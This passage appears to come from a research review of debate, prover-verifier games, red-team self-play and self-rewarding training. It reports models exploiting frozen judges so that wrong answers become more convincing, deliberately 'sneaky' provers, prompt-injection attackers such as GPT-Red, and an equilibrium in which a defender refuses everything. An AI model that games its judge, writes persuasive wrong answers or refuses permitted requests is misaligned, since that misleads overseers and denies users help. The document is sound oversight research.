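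(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*

With *n* = 1, every text is equally likely to be kept, as with an untrained player. With a pool of 50, increasing *n* from 1 to 10 raises the probability of keeping the best text from 2% to 18%. The group could therefore strengthen Alice and Bob separately and compare an ordinary critic with an optimised one.

The main tests used 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, chosen because Sonnet 4.6 solved them between 5% and 60% of the time. On the ten programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less often correct. Adding an ordinary critic removed this effect. Optimising the critic made essentially no further difference in any of the three areas. Results on 30 randomly chosen problems followed the same general pattern.

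A follow-up analysis separated two ways more critiques could help. Averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal, but choosing the most damaging critique added very little, except on programming problems where Alice could reply.

Arcadia Alignment calls its evidence on optimising the critic inconclusive. The estimates became noisier as selection became stronger, so the method could not detect small gains. Results also varied between problems. A stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming problems because it could work out a specific case where the solution failed.

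One of the group's examples shows that the judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. The problem asks how many steps a random walk takes on average to visit every point of a star-shaped network, and the proposed formula was wrong. For the simplest star, with one point on either side of the centre, the formula gives 6. The true answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first end and then four on average to reach the other. One critique also got 6 for this case, and the judge rated the solution as probably right (0.59). A second critique miscalculated the answer as 4 and called the formula wrong, and the judge's score fell to zero.

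The two groups tested different things, which may explain why their conclusions about frozen critics seem to conflict. Arcadia Alignment only selected among answers that the original model had already written. Reinforcement learning can also find answers that the original model would almost never write, and a trick that works on one problem can spread to all the others. In Google DeepMind's runs, posing as the judge spread this way. A frozen critic may therefore be good enough under light optimisation but fail under heavy optimisation. Arcadia Alignment similarly suggests that a stronger critic may help only once Alice has learned to exploit the ordinary one. Testing this would require training Alice for equally long against a frozen critic and, separately, a learning one, with the same judge and problems.

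### Training against past critics

None of these studies reports training against a pool of past critics. The closest evidence is a small 2026 experiment in which neural networks learned to play tic-tac-toe. It compared three choices of opponent: the current opponent, four checkpoints drawn at random, and whichever of four random checkpoints did best against the learner. Training against the strongest of the four was the steadiest and gave the best performance. When training averaged over all four, performance occasionally changed suddenly. Training only against the current opponent was unstable and gave the worst performance.

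The earlier example suggests why choosing the strongest opponent might help in a debate. With nine critics that check for error 1 and one that checks for error 2, an answer with error 2 wins 82% of the time under equal sampling, more often than a correct answer does. If the developer instead draws four of the ten critics and uses the one that Alice does worst against, the critic that checks for error 2 is among the four 40% of the time. The wrong answer then wins only 58% of the time, less often than a correct answer.

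The tic-tac-toe result is very weak evidence about debate, because the game's simple rules decide the winner and there is no judge to mislead. In a debate, the past critic that does best against Alice might be the one best at fooling the judge, and choosing it more often would then make the reward less accurate.

### Prover-estimator debate

In the prime-counting debate, Bob can always find the half that Alice got wrong. But sometimes both debaters can tell that an argument has a flaw and neither can find it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a very large number is prime. A fast test can show that she is wrong, but finding the number's factors may take far too long. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains no factors. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but can only guess which, so Alice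 will usually win.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, first released in 2025, change Bob's task so that it no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. Alice chooses one subclaim and bets that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, or declines to bet.
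4. The debate continues with that subclaim until it reaches one that a person can judge.

In the last round, Alice earns

*s* · (*z* − *p*)

where *p* is Bob's probability that the subclaim is true, *z* is 1 if the human judge finds it true and 0 otherwise, and *s* is +1 if Alice bet that *p* was too low, −1 if it bet too high and 0 if it made no bet. Bob earns the opposite. Earlier rounds have similar bets on whether Bob's probabilities are consistent from one round to the next.

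Suppose there are ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither player knows which. Under the old rules, Bob would pick the false one only 10% of the time. Under the new rules, Bob gives each subclaim a 90% probability of being true. If Alice picks one at random and bets that 90% is too low, Alice gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 otherwise, for an average gain of zero. Alice can profit on average only by knowing something about the subclaims that Bob's probabilities don't reflect.

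This protection against bad arguments also rules out some good ones, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every subclaim. An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ · ε of being wrong, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10. If it needs only a majority of studies to be sound and two thirds of them support it, ρ is 4. Alice may lose with a correct but unstable argument, which makes the method less useful but doesn't reward false answers. (An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. The July 2026 version corrects this.)

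The guarantee requires an equilibrium of a Stackelberg game, with Alice as the Leader and Bob as the Follower. Alice has to go first because the proof constructs Bob by running Alice's policy many times, which is possible only once that policy is fixed. A natural way to train the pair would therefore be to freeze Alice while Bob learns to respond, update Alice, and repeat.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε at every approximate equilibrium of this kind, provided that Alice can answer the subclaims and has a stable argument for nearly every question. "Approximate" here means that each player's payoff is within ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of the best it could get, where *d* is the depth of the debate. For 95% accuracy with ρ = 4 and a depth of five, that is about 0.0000024, on a scale where payoffs run from −1 to 1. Training might work with much less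 precision, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The bound on Bob's computation also grows at least eightfold with each extra subclaim per round.

### An attempt to train a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models to debate reading-comprehension questions. The prover and estimator started as copies of the same model but had separate weights. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every iteration to bring its probabilities closer to the verdicts of a stronger language model, which stood in for the human judge. They updated the prover only every fifth iteration, or 20 times in a run of 100, with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

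Neither model clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in the published example all its probabilities were close to 50%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative with the smallest model and near zero with the larger ones. In the smallest model's run, the prover's KL divergence from the original model barely changed, and Guan and Hou think a frozen prover would have behaved much the same. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

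Guan and Hou's abstract says that the agents "converge to degenerate strategies" and exploit the estimator. This goes further than their measurements, which mostly show two models that hardly learned anything. They describe the failure as structural rather than a matter of scale, yet they list small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts among its likely causes. Training the 8-billion-parameter version for 120 iterations took four days. They did not test obfuscated arguments, and they say their results do not refute the theory.

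The experiment shows that an incentive to be honest is not enough if the models are too weak to act on it. Guan and Hou suggest training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, then freezing it while the prover trains against it, before letting both learn again.

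## Verifiers, red-teamers and judges drawn from earlier versions

Prover-verifier games use the approach Guan and Hou suggest, training a checker first and then freezing it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, used such a game to make a model's solutions to grade-school mathematics problems easier to check. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became so strange that people with 45 seconds per solution often misjudged them. So they added a smaller model, the verifier, which scores how likely a solution is to be correct, and trained the larger model, the prover, to earn high scores.

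### A verifier trained on past provers

Each round has two phases:

1. A verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with an equal share for each earlier round and as many incorrect solutions as correct ones.
2. The researchers freeze the verifier and train a prover against it. Half the time, the prompt tells the prover to be helpful, and it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. Otherwise the prompt tells it to be "sneaky", and it earns reward for incorrect solutions with high scores.

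Both models restart from their initial weights each round, so the rounds differ only in the verifier's examples. The verifier responds to the average of all past provers, as in fictitious play, while each prover responds only to the latest verifier, as in iterated best response. The method needs problems with known answers because both phases depend on knowing which solutions are correct.

Kirchner and colleagues measured robustness by training new provers solely to fool each round's verifier and counting the steps until they succeeded. The number of steps generally rose over five rounds. After the first round, a verifier built with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute withstood every attack of up to 8,000 steps. When the verifier had only a thousandth of the prover's compute, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until round 4.

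The outcome depended on the relative size of the two models.

| Verifier's compute, relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak provers and solutions that were hard to check |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Verifiers became more robust from round to round |
| Equal | Verifiers did not become more robust; provers were strong but hard to check |

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover very similar to the verifier can predict the verifier's mistakes, though they could not rule out badly chosen settings. If they are right, an earlier version of the prover of the same size makes a poor verifier.

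In one variant, provers were rewarded more for taking their assigned role than for convincing the verifier, and verifiers became easier to fool between rounds 1 and 3. The researchers think the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise those styles instead of errors.

Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to check as the original model's and much more often correct. But the prover solved fewer problems than one trained only for correct answers, a gap known as the legibility tax.

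### Separating the solution from the explanation

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put this loss of accuracy at 20 percentage points (60% instead of 80%). To reduce it, they divide the work between two models. They train a solver only for correct answers, then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's solutions for the verifier. The translator must keep the solver's answer in its faithful role and argue for a wrong one in its sneaky role. The table gives accuracy on school mathematics problems, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as solver and translator.

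| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Frozen solver | 57.0% |
| Frozen solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Reproduction of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The reproduction is a less reliable comparison because Kim and Lee used different models, a different learning algorithm and a different verifier loss. They also stopped in round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores. They note that their prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may have lowered its accuracy.

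Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translations easier to check, and their published example is not encouraging. In it, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. The final faithful translation calculates 126 for the second day, then gives the correct answer of 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translation gives 126 as the answer, so the faithful version leaves out the one step that the sneaky version gets wrong.

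They also doubled the weight of each successive round in the verifier's data, so the latest translators always supply just over half of the examples, and by round 8 the original ones supply only 0.2%. In exact fictitious play, weighting recent rounds this way keeps exploitability from falling below a certain level. The second round's verifier did take longer to fool than the first's, but two rounds are too few to show whether later verifiers stop catching early tricks.

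### One model as attacker and defender

Similarly, safety training often alternates between red-teaming, in which an attacker searches for inputs that make a fixed model misbehave, and training the model to resist those inputs. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that each side overfits to a frozen opponent. Its method, Self-RedTeam, first released in 2025, trains a single model in both roles at once. The attacker rewrites a request, the defender answers it, and a frozen classifier decides whether the answer was harmful and whether it was a refusal.

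Their results support the claim about attackers. When the defender stayed fixed, 86.3% of the trained attacker's attempts used the same tactic, whereas in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The table compares defenders based on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Training for both trained versions also included ordinary conversations to preserve their general abilities.

| Training | Attacks that succeed: WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) |
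|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 74.2% | 21.7% | 95.6% |
| Fixed set of attacks | 12.2% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 96.9% |
| Self-play | 8.0% | 37.2% | 10.6% | 96.3% |

Self-play produced a clearly more robust defender on two of these three attack tests and made no difference on the other.

Liu and colleagues also prove that the defender is safe at equilibrium. Suppose a refusal always scores 0 and a harmful answer scores below 0. The defender can always score 0 by refusing, so its equilibrium score is at least 0. If any prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would switch to that prompt. At equilibrium, the defender therefore responds safely to every prompt, by the classifier's standards. The proof assumes the attacker would find any prompt that draws an unsafe response, but a trained attacker may miss many.

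### Refusing everything

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, point out that the proof also applies to a useless defender. Suppose the attacker sends only prompts for which no helpful answer is safe. Refusing everything is then a best response, and no other prompt would bring the defender's score below 0, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. There is also an equilibrium with an ideal defender that helps whenever it safely can, so training that reaches an equilibrium could produce either defender.

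An attacker that never sends harmless requests creates the same problem as a frozen copy that never makes certain moves, because the defender isn't penalized for refusing those requests. *MAGIC* (2026), which trains separate attacker and defender models, uses a stricter kind of equilibrium in which the defender must respond optimally to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. This rules out refusing requests that the defender could safely help with.

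To discourage the defender from refusing harmless requests, Self-RedTeam makes half of the attacker's starting requests harmless and rewards the attacker if the defender refuses one. This usually worked, but a Llama model trained without a private reasoning step answered only 52.8% of harmless requests on one test, compared with 93.6% when it could reason first.

### Shared weights or separate adapters

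La Malfa and colleagues also object to using one set of weights for both roles. When an attack succeeds, training makes the attack more likely and also teaches the defender to resist it, and both updates change the same weights. Write J_A and J_D for the attacker's and defender's expected rewards. A small defender update with step size η changes the attacker's expected reward by about

η · ⟨∇J_A, ∇J_D⟩

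which is positive if the two gradients point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposite ones. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the model settles into a middle ground where its attacks put little pressure on its defence. The formula shows that the roles can interfere, but not that the pressure has to disappear. They also argue that shared training discourages attacks that the defender already resists, but a separate attacker would learn to avoid failed attacks too.

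The proposed alternative, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes the base model and trains two adapters, small sets of added weights, one for each role. Each adapter setting adds between 0.9% and 3.3% to the parameter count. The table shows how often attacks in WildGuardTest succeeded.

| Model size (parameters) | Original model | Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 28.2% | 23.4% | 12.2% |
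| 7 billion | 27.9% | 17.8% | 16.9% |
| 14 billion | 14.6% | 11.6% | 13.1% |

Separate adapters helped the smallest model most, but at 14 billion parameters Self-RedTeam did slightly better. The evidence that separate adapters help is stronger for attackers. Against the original 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, attackers with separate adapters succeeded in 35% and 24% of attempts, compared with 18% and 9% for Self-RedTeam's attackers. Attackers with separate adapters also succeeded more often against Self-RedTeam's defenders (17% and 18%) than Self-RedTeam's attackers did against defenders with separate adapters (6% at both sizes).

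These comparisons do not isolate the effect of sharing weights, because Self-RedTeam also retrains the whole model. Comparing separate adapters with a single shared adapter would be a fairer test. Adapter training was also sometimes unstable, and some runs ended up producing nonsense.

### Training against many earlier models

Training an attacker against a defender that is also learning does not guarantee varied attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for its recent production models. Much of the training focused on prompt injection, the use of untrusted text to try to redirect an AI agent. In preliminary self-play with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies even though both sides were learning. An early version trained against nine frozen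 defenders found weaknesses specific to each, and an attack that worked on one did not always work on the others. Using a variety of defenders may therefore matter as much for producing varied attacks as using defenders that learn.

In a smaller experiment, defenders trained against a learning attacker still became more robust than defenders trained against frozen attackers. Later attackers also did better than earlier ones against almost every saved version of the defender, which suggests that training was not simply cycling.

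GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against past OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a later test, GPT-Red could try attacks on GPT-5.6 before submitting one, and fewer than 4% succeeded. This test favours GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had not trained against GPT-5.6. The defences of KataGo, a Go program, also held up well against familiar adversaries, but they failed against newly trained ones.

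### Models that score their own answers

In self-rewarding training, the model's own judgments determine which answers are rewarded. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model writes several answers, scores them and is trained to prefer the ones it scored highest. The updated model then judges the answers in the next round. The paper reports that the model became better at judging as well as answering, but predicts that the gains will level off.

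A developer can also keep the original model as the judge. For example, *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) tests a version in which a frozen copy of the base model labels each answer correct or incorrect.

Neither a frozen judge nor an updated one adds outside information about what is correct. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a simple self-reward, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives an answer. Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time and B 40%, and each round makes an ideal update with a KL penalty of strength 1 for moving away from the latest model. If the judge is updated every round, A's share rises to 69%, 84% and then 96% over three rounds. If the original model remains the judge, it rises to 69%, 77% and then 84%. Freezing the judge slows the shift towards A but doesn't stop it, even if A is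 wrong.

*Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) measured how an updated judge can drift in an experiment with driving policies. A critic decided after each round whether to keep the new policy. When the critic learned from its own labels, the gap between its verdicts and those of a judge outside the training loop was 0.095 after one round, compared with 0.045 when it learned from true labels. In every run, the critic trained on its own labels kept a policy that did worse in an unfamiliar city than the one it replaced, while the outside judge rejected all 15 new policies.

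### Convincing a judge that does not change

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts about their answers to school mathematics problems. The judge had no access to the correct answers. The 4-billion-parameter model's approval of its answers rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

The judge could have become more lenient, so Zhou also scored the answers with the original, unchanged model. The original model accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after the first round, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. This can also happen when the judge is a different model, as it did when Google DeepMind's debaters trained against a frozen judge without a critic.

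Adding judges from other model families did not solve the problem. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that had to be unanimous accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% after. When Zhou used this kind of panel as the reward, the share rose to 73%.

The difference between the judge's approval rate and the model's true accuracy is

approval − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) · FP − accuracy · FN

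where FP is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and FN is the share of correct answers that it rejects. The gap cannot exceed the model's error rate, so a more accurate model has less room to exploit the judge. Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by preventing the models from reasoning. When they could reason, accuracy was between 76% and 88% before training and the gap was only 9 to 13 percentage points.

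When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, its acceptance of wrong answers fell to 1.2%. Telling it only to recalculate left the rate at 72%. When Zhou used a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers during training. This method works only if the judge can solve the problem. In a programming test, writing its own solution first made the smallest judge less reliable, because most of its solutions were wrong.

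Other experiments show that a fixed judge can be harder to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against fixed judges eventually earned almost the maximum reward. A stronger judge's scores showed that the models had severely exploited the judges that did not reason. When the training judges did reason, the stronger judge's scores rose too, slowly at first and then sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps. The stronger judge was also a language model, so the models may have given better answers or found a trick that worked on both judges.

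*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked its judge against known answers throughout training. The judge gave each answer a probability of being correct, and the average reward never exceeded the model's true accuracy. Each run covered only 25,600 answers, so the model might still learn to exploit the judge's errors with longer training.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

A model used as a judge may also prefer its own work to another model's. Early measurements could not separate this bias from real differences in quality, since a judge that writes better answers should often prefer its own. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores for its own answers with reference judgements of their quality.

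Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found that a judge's uncertainty can also look like self-preference. A judge that could not answer a question correctly may also be unsure which answer is better, and so choose its own wrong answer by chance. They measured how often each judge chose its own wrong answer over a better one, then how often it chose another model's wrong answer instead. On average, uncertainty explained 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

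Some preference remained, especially in larger models. On one test of general helpfulness, the corrected preference was −2 percentage points for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 5 points at 7 billion, 9 at 14 billion and 12 at 32 billion. Developers usually want their most capable models as judges, so the low average may be less reassuring than it looks.

Part of the effect depends on whether the judge believes an answer is its own. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models make selections instead of writing text, so writing style could not reveal the author. Self-preference disappeared when judges did not know who had made a selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation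 of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found a stronger preference for answers the judge recognised as its own.

In self-rewarding training, the judge compares answers that all come from the learner, so a preference that raised all their scores equally would not change the ranking. But if the judge favours particular features of its own writing, the learner can score higher by exaggerating those features.
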